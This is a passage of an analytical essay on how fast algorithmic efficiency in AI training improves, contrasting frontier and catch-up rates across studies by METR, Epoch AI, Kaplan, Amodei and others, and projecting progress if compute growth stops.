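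The lack of a break is surprising if Pachocki is right that even a small drop in loss brings a large gain in intelligence as loss approaches its unknown minimum. Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered a possible answer on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how well they use many tokens in a row to work through a problem. A model can improve at the second skill with little change in its loss, and the capability indices don't limit how many tokens it uses. The balance between the two skills has varied over time in OpenAI's models. The index could therefore have kept climbing at a similar pace while the source of the gains changed from long reasoning in 2024 and 2025 to better pretraining in 2026.

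This is a hypothesis in a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its reports. An earlier Epoch AI result is loosely consistent with it. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in capabilities around the arrival of reasoning models, and three of the four measures it checked showed one. The exception was WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test in which a model has only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning had not focused on tasks of that kind. A frontier rate calculated from that test would have left out much of the improvement from reasoning training.

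### Kaplan's claim about training compute

Kaplan argues that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. The main evidence is that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

GPT-4.5 probably took about 2×10^26 FLOP for pretraining and scored 138 on Epoch AI's index. The record on that index was 155 at the start of 2026. A Claude model that broke this record with less than 10^26 FLOP would have scored at least 17 points higher than GPT-4.5 with less than half the compute. More training compute can't explain such a gain, so the frontier rate must have been well above 1×. Much of the gain may have come from reasoning training, which GPT-4.5 lacked, and a gain that large may not happen every year.

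*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes most of the gains to compute, but it leaves out much of the period in which Claude models improved without very large training runs. Its estimate of GPT-4.5's compute is also probably too high.

Such errors may be common. Kaplan says public estimates of the training compute of Claude models have typically been too high. If outsiders overestimate the compute of new models more than that of old ones, they underestimate efficiency gains. For example, if a new model took 10^26 FLOP but a database lists it at 3×10^26, and the figures for older models are correct, the estimated gain is a third of the true gain. If the estimates are too high by the same factor in every year, the estimated rate of efficiency gains is unaffected.

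Kaplan's evidence indicates the direction of the change in efficiency but not its rate. Anthropic's training compute could have been flat, falling or growing quickly below the upper limit of 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic has not published a figure for each model. A model trained with 9×10^25 FLOP would fit the claim as well as one trained with 2×10^25, but the efficiency gains they imply differ by a factor of 4.5.

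### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had better access than most outsiders because Anthropic gave it internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

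On an index that rises by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, doubling the points gained per year requires squaring the yearly growth multiple of effective compute. If a leader's training compute grows 4.2× a year and its efficiency 6×, as in the rough calculation from Ho and colleagues' data, its effective compute grows about 25× a year. Doubling the pace requires growth of about 635×, and if training compute still grows 4.2×, efficiency must improve about 150× a year. It seems more likely that Anthropic also increased its training compute faster, or that reinforcement learning now adds more points per unit of compute than the old slope predicts. METR's estimate is therefore evidence of faster progress at Anthropic, but not of a particular rate of efficiency gain at the frontier.

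The acceleration also shows up in public scores. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose another 15.6 points by the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a pace of about 22 points a year. Claude Opus 5 did not beat that score in July, so extending the period to late July lowers the pace to 19 points a year. Public data suggest progress became 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, a somewhat smaller speedup than METR's estimate.

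It is less clear whether AI's help with research caused the change. In a late 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by a factor of about two, but at different times. OpenAI sped up in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and AI agents were still too weak to be a plausible cause. Anthropic sped up in late 2025, perhaps because it began large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. But Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and it scored 7.5 points higher than the Claude model released four months earlier. nostalgebraist's account therefore depends on the scale of Anthropic's reinforcement learning, which the company has not published.

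The acceleration could also have been partly a one-time jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's index scores in several ways and found that a sudden improvement with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, matched the points quite well. METR's own trend line rises by 29 points a year. dprkay accepts METR's argument that a jump alone doesn't explain the scores. How much of the acceleration was a jump matters for forecasts, because a jump raises scores once while a steeper slope keeps adding points every year.

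In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd lists reasons why Mythos might have stood out. One is chance, since a single model is weak evidence of a trend. Anthropic may also have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos cost users about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times larger, and a company cannot keep repeating such an increase. Todd also considers whether models are learning general skills for long tasks, in which case the faster pace should continue. He doubts that AI had made Anthropic's researchers three times as productive.

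Another of Todd's explanations is that Anthropic had been behind and caught up. Epoch AI's scores are consistent with this. In late September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 3.1 points behind the leader, GPT-5, and over the following months Google and OpenAI kept raising the record. When Claude Fable 5 took the record in June 2026, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, by only 0.8 points. Only those 0.8 points of Anthropic's 15.6-point rise went beyond what other companies' models had already reached. Most of the rise could in principle have been catch-up, though this doesn't prove that Anthropic copied anyone. A company's own scores separate frontier gains from catch-up only while that company is ahead.

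### Teachers and experiments inside the company

A leading company may also have a stronger model of its own to copy. OpenAI's chart includes an unreleased model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, and METR's graph includes several unreleased Anthropic models. Either company could use such a model to write training data for the models it sells. If a Claude model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP had learned from an internal model trained with 3×10^26 FLOP, Kaplan's argument would overstate the efficiency gain more than fourfold. The argument would hold if the teachers were earlier models of similar size, but nobody outside Anthropic knows which is the case.

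Training compute also excludes the compute used for the experiments behind each improvement. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though most of the resulting Claude models took relatively little of it to train. OpenAI's spending on research compute was growing quickly while its pretraining loss stayed flat, and some of the improvements that reached its models in 2026 presumably came from experiments run with that compute. The companies' figures therefore show how far the frontier moved while research compute kept growing. Estimating how much slower progress would have been without that growth would require the experiment compute behind each model, which neither company has published.

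## Why quoted rates range from 2× to 60× a year

A single data set can produce rates near both ends of this range. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* reports that improvements shared by all developers made training 7.5 times more efficient between the study's first and last periods. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, so the rate is about 3.5× a year. In the same data, the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the full 29 months, or about 41× a year. The 7.5× figure is an average across 809 models, while the 8,000× figure also includes the effects of individual developers' techniques and the peculiarities of particular models. Many other published rates differ for similar reasons, and some don't measure training compute.

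### Amodei's guess of 4×

The figure of about 4× a year comes from *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He started from 1.68× a year, which he attributed to a 2020 paper by his team. This is almost certainly Hernandez and Brown's rate for matching AlexNet, which is a catch-up rate for image classifiers. Amodei thought that progress had sped up since then and that the old figure left out hardware and how efficiently models run on it, but he gave no data for the 4×.

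The essay is about the cost of training in dollars, and it isn't clear whether the 4× includes better chips. If it does, and better chips increase computation per dollar by 1.3× a year, about 3.1× a year remains for everything else.

Amodei used the 4× rate to judge whether DeepSeek-V3's training cost was on trend, which is a catch-up question. After a year at that rate, a model as good as the leading American ones should cost a quarter as much to train. He judged DeepSeek-V3 to be worse than those models by perhaps another factor of two, so one eighth of their cost would have been on trend. But he also argued that companies spend all such savings on training smarter models, which is a claim about the frontier and requires the improvements to work at the leader's scale. Amodei was in a position to know whether they did, but his essay doesn't include evidence that would let readers check.

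### What prices measure

Rates based on prices measure changes in the cost of running a finished model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) collected the lowest available prices per token from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. They estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, leaving out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

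| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, adjusted for hardware (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3× | 4.6× | 3.2× (1.5× to 6.8×) |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7× | 4.7× | 3.3× (1.4× to 7.9×) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7× | – | – |

Any company can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues divided out the fall in hardware prices and were left with about 3× a year, which they attribute to algorithmic progress, including better data and distillation.

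This 3× depends heavily on the choice of models. When the sample includes all open-weight models, the adjusted rate is 1.9× for mathematics and 0.85× for science, which would mean efficiency in science got slightly worse. The hardware adjustment also seems a little too large. It is based on hardware costs falling 30% a year (a factor of 1.43), but the underlying estimate is that performance per dollar rises 30% a year (a factor of 1.3). Using 1.3 would give 3.5× and 3.6×.

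Other price-based rates are much higher. Epoch AI found that the price of matching earlier results fell by 9× to 900× a year, depending on the result. That analysis used prices per token, so it did not count the extra tokens that reasoning models generate. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found a fall of 10× a year. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* points out that both analyses mixed proprietary and open-weight models. Some of the fall may therefore reflect shrinking profit margins.

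Developers often train small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run, so a lower price doesn't imply less training compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate that cutting the compute needed to run a model tenfold takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model on their benchmarks rose by 3× to 18× a year, even as prices for older capabilities fell.

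### Ho's estimate of 10×

Anson Ho, who co-wrote the regression studies of 2024 and 2025, estimated in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI that the rate is about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2× and 50×. Ho made this personal estimate after reviewing the published studies, and admits that it might change from one day to the next.

Ho's estimate of 10× a year is meant to cover post-training fully, unlike most published rates. The only yearly figure for post-training in Ho's survey is 3×, an informal estimate given without reasoning in Anthropic's safety policy. Multiplying it by 3× for pretraining would give 9×, but Ho doesn't claim to have reached 10× that way, and the two gains may overlap.

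Ho defines the rate as the fall in compute needed to reach the same capability, which is catch-up. The essay also applies this rate to the frontier, suggesting that leading companies could build human-level AI with much less compute than today's methods would need. Any part of the 10× that comes from distillation would have to be removed before applying the rate to the frontier.

### The rates side by side

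| Source | Rate a year | Question it answers | Models sampled | Are distilled models included? | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 1.57× | How much do newer recipes and data help small models? | Models trained for the experiment | No | Both, if it holds at larger scales |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.23× | How far ahead of LSTMs are modern methods at the largest scale? | Small trained models, extrapolated | No | Frontier, but includes gains from growing compute |
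| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7×, often quoted as 3× | How fast does the compute for a given pretraining loss fall? | 231 models, 2012–2023 | Unclear | Both, if everyone gains equally |
| Anthropic's safety policy | 3× | How much does post-training add? | None given | Unclear | Unclear |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3× | How fast does the computing cost of running a model with a given score fall? | Open-weight models, 2024–2025 | Yes | Neither directly |
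| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.5× | How much growth in task length does compute leave unexplained? | Models with measured time horizons | Unclear | Mainly frontier |
| *Is there "Secret Sauce"* | 3.5× (7.5× in about 19 months) | How much progress do all developers share? | 809 models, 2022–2025 | Yes | Both, mixed together |
| Amodei | 4× | How fast does the cost of training to a given capability fall? | None given | Not addressed | Used for both |
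| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | How fast does the compute for a given index score fall? | Models at the frontier of capability | No, as far as possible | Both, if the gain is equal at all scales |
| Ho, in the Epoch AI essay | 10× | How fast does the compute for a given capability fall, with post-training? | A judgement from several studies | In some of the studies | Mainly catch-up |
| Scher | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted mean) | How fast does the least compute for a given score fall? | Record-setting models, 2023–2025 | Yes | Catch-up |
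| Epoch AI, on prices | 9× to 900× | How fast does the price per token at a given score fall? | Proprietary and open-weight models | Unclear | Neither directly |

The highest rates for training compute come from models chosen because they reached a known capability level with unusually little compute. The lowest come from experiments that leave out post-training and teacher models. Statistical noise widens the range further, especially for Scher's estimates.

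### Why several sources agree on roughly 3×

The essayist Steve Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the agreement among the rates near 3× is a coincidence, so they may not confirm one another. His examples are the 2024 regression, Amodei's 4× and the 3× from prices.

Byrnes attributes the regression's high estimate to methods whose advantage grows with compute. Suppose the Transformer's lead over LSTMs was ten times larger at 2025 levels of training compute than at 2018 levels. That extra factor of ten could appear in a regression as seven years of progress at about 1.4× a year, even if nobody had improved the Transformer in that time. A reader objected that the data include many models from after 2018, at different dates and scales, so the regression should show if newer ones were no better for the same compute. That would be true if the sample contained only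 Transformers, but the 2024 study fitted the same exponents to older designs too. If those exponents are too low for Transformers, the regression will attribute some of the benefit of their extra compute to the passage of time.

Byrnes suspects Amodei of double counting. Suppose a company doubles its number of chips, but the share of their capacity in use falls from 60% to 40% because more chips are harder to connect. Its engineers then restore the 60%. Multiplying the doubling of chips by a 1.5× efficiency gain gives 3×, but the company can do only twice as many operations as before. This objection applies more to how forecasters might use Amodei's 4× than to the number itself, because he was writing about cost, which better use of chips does reduce. Multiplying his figure by growth in actual operations would count that improvement twice.

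The cost of training can fall much faster than the number of operations it takes. Nanochat, a small recent model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier, so the cost fell 600-fold, or 2.5× a year. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed 6×, faster software 2.5×, better learning methods 5× and better data 8×. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, and together they give 40×, or 1.7× a year.

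Byrnes attributes the fall in running costs mostly to distillation. One reader replied that distillation should help only once, when developers first adopt it. Byrnes answered that teacher models keep improving, so a student with 40 billion parameters and a strong new teacher might match one with 100 billion parameters and an older teacher.

Byrnes is right that these are different quantities, but they are related, since a method that makes small models better can cut both training and running costs. If the same gains explained both, though, the two rates should differ. When developers balance network size and training text in the usual way, the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute. A threefold fall in training compute then reduces a model's size and its running cost per token by a factor of only about 1.7. Cutting running costs threefold this way would take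 a ninefold fall in training compute.

Tadepalli nevertheless relies on this agreement to estimate how fast AI becomes cheaper to run, which helps determine whether AI research could keep accelerating without more compute. Tadepalli says that the training and running figures "agree". Because the price data are thin, Tadepalli gives them half the total weight and splits the other half among three training-based estimates, which yields a combined rate of 2.5× a year. In Tadepalli's model, one condition for sustained acceleration is that a certain ratio exceeds 1. The ratio is 1.07 with the combined rate, but would be 1.36 with the price-based rate alone.

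*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) likewise describes the 3× yearly efficiency gain for running models as "mirroring" the 3× to 6× for training. It uses the figure for running models to predict that today's AI workloads will become at least 4× cheaper each year, which is consistent with where that figure comes from. It also multiplies 3× for training by 1.5× for better hardware and 2.5× for growing investment to get effective compute growth of about 10× a year. But its main example for the training figure is the fall in compute needed to match AlexNet, which is a catch-up rate. If the frontier rate were 1.5× rather than 3×, the leaders' effective compute would grow about a thousand times less over a decade.

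### Two policy uses traced to their sources

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) lists better algorithms as a driver of frontier progress, alongside compute and data. It puts the contribution of algorithms at 2× to 6× a year, citing one 2024 study. When rounded, the 95% interval from the 2024 regression, 1.8× to 6.3×, matches this range.

That regression is a poor source for a frontier rate in 2026. It used pretraining loss, its data ended in 2023, and most of its models were far smaller than the leading models. It also left out post-training, which Bengio and colleagues identify as a growing source of improvement. The range may therefore be too high for pretraining at the frontier and too low for frontier progress as a whole. In one passage they also call the range a "performance gain", but needing a sixth of the compute doesn't make a model six times better.

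The same source fits their warning to regulators better, because the warning is about catch-up and the regression estimated the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. They write that if progress continues at the upper end of current estimates, models could match a given capability with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. But their arithmetic is wrong. Four years at 6× a year would reduce the compute needed by about 1,300×, while a reduction of 10 to 100 times corresponds to only 1.8× to 3.2× a year. Scher's preferred rate of 20× a year would give 160,000×.

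*The Closing Window* takes its range of 3× to 60× from the 2024 regression, Ho's essay and Scher. It uses the range to estimate how soon people could train a dangerous model below a legal compute limit or on small, unmonitored clusters. Scher's estimate suits this purpose better than the regression because it tracks the least compute that any model used to reach a given score, and it includes distilled models. But the true rate could easily lie outside the range, because both ends are central estimates, not bounds. The 60× is Scher's rounded average, and Scher's 80% interval runs from 2× to 200×.

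Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP and an unmonitored cluster can supply only 10^24. If training efficiency improves 3× a year, the cluster could train such a model after about 4.2 years. At 20× a year it would take about 1.5 years, and at 60× about 1.1 years.

These times assume that somebody has already built the dangerous model, which the proposed limits are supposed to prevent. If the limits succeed, small developers will have no such model to distill and no proof that a particular approach works. Reaching that capability would then require frontier-advancing gains, and Scher's rate is probably too high for those. The catch-up rate is the right one if a company trains the model before the limits take effect, or secretly afterwards.

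## Projecting the frontier if compute stops growing

Leading developers have so far improved their models with both more compute and better methods. If a treaty, a chip shortage or a loss of investor confidence stopped the growth in compute, all further progress would have to come from better methods and data. The size of the slowdown would depend on the frontier rate and on which kind of compute stopped growing.

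### Three scenarios and today's growth

A legal limit on the size of training runs might stop only the largest runs from growing. Developers could still buy more chips for experiments every year. In a harsher scenario, research compute stops growing too, so developers have to look for better methods with the same computing power each year. In a third scenario, training and research compute both keep growing, but more slowly.

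Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, at about 2.5× a year, and each year a dollar spent on chips buys about 1.49 times as much performance as the year before. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the latest yearly growth in total computing capacity at 2.6×.

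Leading developers have increased their training compute faster than the world's supply of chips has grown, by training for longer and taking a larger share of those chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they kept growing 4× a year and the world 3×, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. To sustain 4× growth, the industry would then have to more than double its spending every year, from around $1 trillion in 2027, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

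Construction times also suggest that compute growth will slow. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a large data center takes one to two years to build and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. On that basis, a trillion-dollar cluster would be ready around 2035, instead of around 2030 as the current trend implies. Some data centers are built faster, such as xAI's Colossus, which took 122 days.

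Freezing spending would not completely stop compute growth. With a constant budget, a developer would still get more computing power each year as chips improved, and it could keep using many of the chips it already had.

### A thousandfold rise in effective compute

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the leaders' effective compute will reach 1,000 times its present level, a rise of three orders of magnitude. If training compute is multiplied by g each year and the frontier rate is a, then

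years = 3 / (log₁₀ g + log₁₀ a)

If compute grows 5× a year and the frontier rate is 3× a year, a gain of three orders of magnitude takes 3 / (0.70 + 0.48), or about 2.6 years. If compute is flat, g is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the whole gain has to come from methods.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute grows 5× a year | Compute grows 2.5× a year | Compute grows 1.49× a year | Flat compute |
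|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.6 years | 3.4 years | 4.6 years | 6.3 years |
| 1.5× | 3.4 years | 5.2 years | 8.6 years | 17 years |
| 20× (a catch-up rate, used by mistake) | 1.5 years | 1.8 years | 2.0 years | 2.3 years |

In the 2.5× column, training runs grow only about as fast as chip sales do now, and in the 1.49× column, they grow only about as fast as chips get cheaper.

Suppose the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index corresponds to effective compute growing 15× a year (5 × 3). Three orders of magnitude of effective compute would then add about 36 points, the gap between GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026).

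At a frontier rate of 3×, halting compute growth adds 3.7 years. At 1.5×, it adds almost 14, because at that rate most of the leaders' progress came from compute. Both rates are assumptions. The 3× rate is close to several published estimates, and 1.5× is the upper limit from the controlled experiments on pretraining recipes.

The bottom row uses 20× a year, Scher's preferred estimate of the catch-up rate, and the leaders would then need 2.3 years on flat compute. Comparing this with the 2.6 years in the top row, where compute grows 5× a year, would wrongly suggest that halting compute growth causes no delay, because the top row uses a frontier rate. A forecaster who used 20× for both would find that the halt adds 0.8 years, though both dates would probably be much too early.

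### The argument for leaving out catch-up gains

The case for leaving catch-up gains out of such a projection runs as follows.

1. The projection concerns capability levels that no model has reached, whereas researchers measure catch-up at levels that some model has reached.
2. Part of the catch-up gain depends on the earlier model. Followers train on its outputs, copy its developer's methods and know from its existence that the goal is attainable.
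3. The leader can't obtain that part of the gain at the frontier, because no better model exists for it to learn from.
4. If the frontier stands still, followers eventually reach it, and from then on they have nothing better to copy either.
5. A forecast of the frontier should therefore use only the gains that would let a leader get further with its own compute.

The first premise follows from the definitions, and distillation is the clearest case of the second and third. To see why catch-up runs out, suppose a leader scores 150 with 10^26 FLOP and makes no further progress. A follower with 10^25 FLOP only copies, and the compute needed to score 150 falls 20× a year, so the follower reaches 150 after about nine months. A year after that, 5×10^23 FLOP is enough, but the best score is still 150. The catch-up rate can stay high for some time after all followers with 10^25 FLOP have caught up,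 because developers with less compute are still reaching 150.

The argument is compatible with a high frontier rate. Better data, practice environments and reasoning training can all reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities and help the leader reach new ones. A forecaster should count these gains to the extent that they work at the leader's scale, and shouldn't subtract the catch-up rate from the frontier rate, since one improvement can contribute to both. Cheaper models might also help the leader indirectly, for example by doing research.

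### Why the frontier rate itself may fall

A frontier rate measured while compute was growing may not hold once growth stops, partly because some methods become more valuable with scale, as the Transformer did in the MIT experiments. If compute grows 5× a year and a method's advantage grows with scale as the Transformer's did, that advantage nearly doubles every year, even if nobody improves the method.

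An estimate that compares new models with a fixed old method may count that doubling as a frontier gain, though it isn't one. If the doubling accounted for a factor of 2 in a measured rate of 3×, only 1.5× would remain after compute stopped growing. The projected gain would then take 17 years instead of 6.3.

Larger training runs also make new kinds of improvement worthwhile. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho suggests that training on human preferences and training models to reason would probably have been a waste of time at the scale of GPT-2, though both became very important at the scales of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* discusses a similar case in network design, multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for relating tokens to one another. Researchers tested it mainly on small models when it appeared in 2019, but saving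 memory matters more in large ones. If training runs stopped growing, developers would still find improvements that suit the existing scale, but they would miss those that become useful only at larger scales.

How much a halt in compute growth matters depends on where efficiency gains come from. Ho thinks data improvements may be less tied to scale than algorithmic changes, so a developer might keep advancing with better practice environments. He doubts that large gains at fixed compute are easy to find, since researchers would probably have found them already, but he doesn't rule them out.

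The other reason is that discovering new methods takes experiments. According to Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining, many ideas that look good in small tests fail in large ones, so small experiments aren't enough.

Whitfill and colleagues describe this with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

yearly growth in A = constant × E^λ / A^β

A is the efficiency of current methods, E is the compute used for experiments, λ determines how much research speeds up when E increases, and β determines how quickly further improvements get harder to find. While E grows at a steady rate, it can offset the rising difficulty, and A also grows at a steady rate. If E stops growing, nothing offsets the rising difficulty, and A grows by a smaller percentage each year.

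The size of this effect depends heavily on β. The next table starts from a frontier rate of 3× and holds training compute and experiment compute constant. The values of β are invented because Whitfill and colleagues estimate only the ratio λ/β (about 0.95 at OpenAI).

| β | Pace of research after a tenfold efficiency gain, compared with the start | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6.3 |
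| 0.1 | 79% | 9.1 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 21 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 56 |

The estimate of 6.3 years therefore assumes that improvements never get harder to find or that something else offsets the added difficulty. More experiments could offset it if only the largest training runs had stopped growing. If research compute had also stopped growing, the offset would have to come from more or better research labor, including AI labor. However, AI systems doing research also need chips, so a fixed supply of compute would limit how many could work at once.

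A developer with a fixed amount of compute could still enlarge its training runs for a while by doing fewer experiments. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes a tenth of research and development compute. Raising that share to half would make a training run five times larger, equal to one year of recent growth. But it would also reduce experiment compute from nine tenths of the total to half, and the developer could not repeat a fivefold increase. Epoch AI likewise thinks that shifting compute from experiments to training could keep training runs growing 5× a year for only one or two years after a developer's total compute begins to slow.

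### The forecast by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker

Whitfill and colleagues used this equation to forecast how slower compute growth would affect the time horizon of AI agents on software tasks. Their forecast avoids the catch-up problem because it extrapolates the performance of OpenAI's leading models rather than the falling amount of compute needed to match older models.

The time horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's compute for training and experiments had also grown exponentially. If training and experiment compute grow in proportion, the model implies that

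future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

where all the growth rates are logarithmic. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Some of the loss comes directly from smaller training runs and the rest from slower improvement in methods.

The projection of future compute combines OpenAI's own spending forecasts up to 2030 with continued improvement in chips, then holds growth at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and then slows. AI agents reach a one-month horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033, four years later than if the old trend had continued. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones have longer delays because more of the remaining progress takes place after the slowdown begins.

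The forecast relies on several strong assumptions, including that the relationship between effective compute and the time horizon will keep its present form. Whitfill and colleagues checked this relationship on only two model families. The points lie fairly close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, but the trend flattens somewhat for the largest models. When they let the benefit of extra compute decline in this way, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

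Their main model also leaves out researchers' labor. They added it in an appendix, using an estimate that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6× a year. With labor included, halving the growth of compute still reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model.

A complete halt makes labor more important. If compute growth falls from 4× a year to zero in the version with staff, progress eventually continues at about a seventh of its original rate. A horizon that had doubled every seven months would then double about every four years. This is a long-run result, because research would slow gradually, and it assumes that staff could keep growing 1.6× a year while compute did not.

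Whitfill and colleagues say that their main model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems speed up AI research without additional compute. If AI researchers could greatly reduce the need for experiments, the delays would be shorter. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time-horizon measure, also expected a milder effect, predicting that compute limits would slow the trend somewhat and that more investment in algorithms would partly compensate.

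### Slower growth in the AI Futures Model

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), the main model of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, assumes that shortages of chips, energy, money and skilled people may slow the growth of a leading developer's compute and staff. Like the work of Whitfill and colleagues, it includes experiment compute as an input to research, but it also models how AI increasingly does the work of human researchers.

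One of the model's main outputs is the date when AI can do all of a leading company's coding. With one forecaster's settings, the median date for a closely related milestone was about five years later than in the group's previous model. About one year of the change came from slower growth in compute and staff, and about another year came from including experiment compute. The rest came from updated parameters and from smaller expected benefits of AI in research before full automation.

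These delays assume a slowdown rather than a halt, so they are weak evidence about the flat-compute columns in the tables above. They also depend on when the milestone would otherwise arrive. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. A slowdown that begins in 2028 can delay a milestone expected in late 2029 by much more than one expected in mid-2028.

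*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a later version of the model that handles cuts in compute more realistically. This version simulates the leader's training run, because a company benefits from a better method only after using compute to train a model with it. Earlier versions in effect let new methods improve models the company had already trained. The change makes progress after full coding automation somewhat slower and makes it possible to estimate the effects of policies that restrict compute.

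The model's compute growth forecasts date from December 2025, and one of the group's forecasters now expects more spending on data centers than he did then. The model also assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. Another forecaster thinks that modeling data separately would probably make the predicted milestones slightly later.

Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains may matter more than any of these refinements. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of two key uncertainties in its forecast. If compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, METR expects efficiency to rise by a factor of 1,000 to 100 million by 2035. Over nine years, that is an average gain of about 2.2× to 7.7× a year. If compute stayed flat, effective compute would take nine years to rise a thousandfold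 at the lower rate and about three and a half years at the higher rate.

### Progress in 2026 without much larger training runs

Recent progress is the best evidence that a halt in the growth of training compute might matter less than the top two rows of the first table suggest. Some Claude models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists in a summary of its findings is that of Grok 4, which came out in mid-2025 and used about 5×10^26 FLOP. Yet the best score on Epoch AI's index rose by 16 points between August 2025 and September 2026.

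If the leaders' training compute had been flat during that time, better methods and data would have produced all of the roughly 15 points a year. At that pace, the 36 points that correspond to three orders of magnitude would take about two and a half years, the same as in the forecast with growing compute. Capping training runs at their present size would then have slowed progress little.

But training compute may not have been flat. Epoch AI has little information on closed models released since early 2025, so larger runs could be missing from its list. Anthropic's runs could also have grown while staying below 10^26 FLOP. Compute has grown by an average of 5× a year since 2020, and growth over the past year could have been much slower without stopping.

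Some of the recent gains may also be hard to repeat. Kokotajlo attributed much of the faster progress since 2024 to a rapid increase in reinforcement learning. Because it started as a small part of training, developers could increase it many times over without making their total training compute much larger. That stops being possible once reinforcement learning accounts for most of the total, and Kokotajlo expected progress to then slow toward its older trend. If this is right, a cap on training runs would slow progress more in a few years than it would have in 2026.

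The leaders' recent progress is even weaker evidence of what would happen if research compute stopped growing, because that compute was still growing. Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic reportedly doubled its quarterly compute spending to about $6 billion between the first and second quarters of 2026. These sums include the cost of serving customers, so we can't tell from them how much compute went into research. But with increases this large, both companies could probably run more experiments as they looked for improvements.

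The case therefore supports a fairly high rate of frontier-advancing efficiency gains while research compute grows and the largest training runs don't. It doesn't show how quickly that rate would fall if a treaty or shortage also froze research compute, and nobody has observed a leading developer in that situation.

### Existing capabilities would still spread

Catch-up gains matter for a different forecast, of how many developers can reach existing capabilities. Suppose training runs stop growing just after a leader trains a model with 10^26 FLOP. Every other developer has a fixed budget, but the compute needed to match that model keeps falling.

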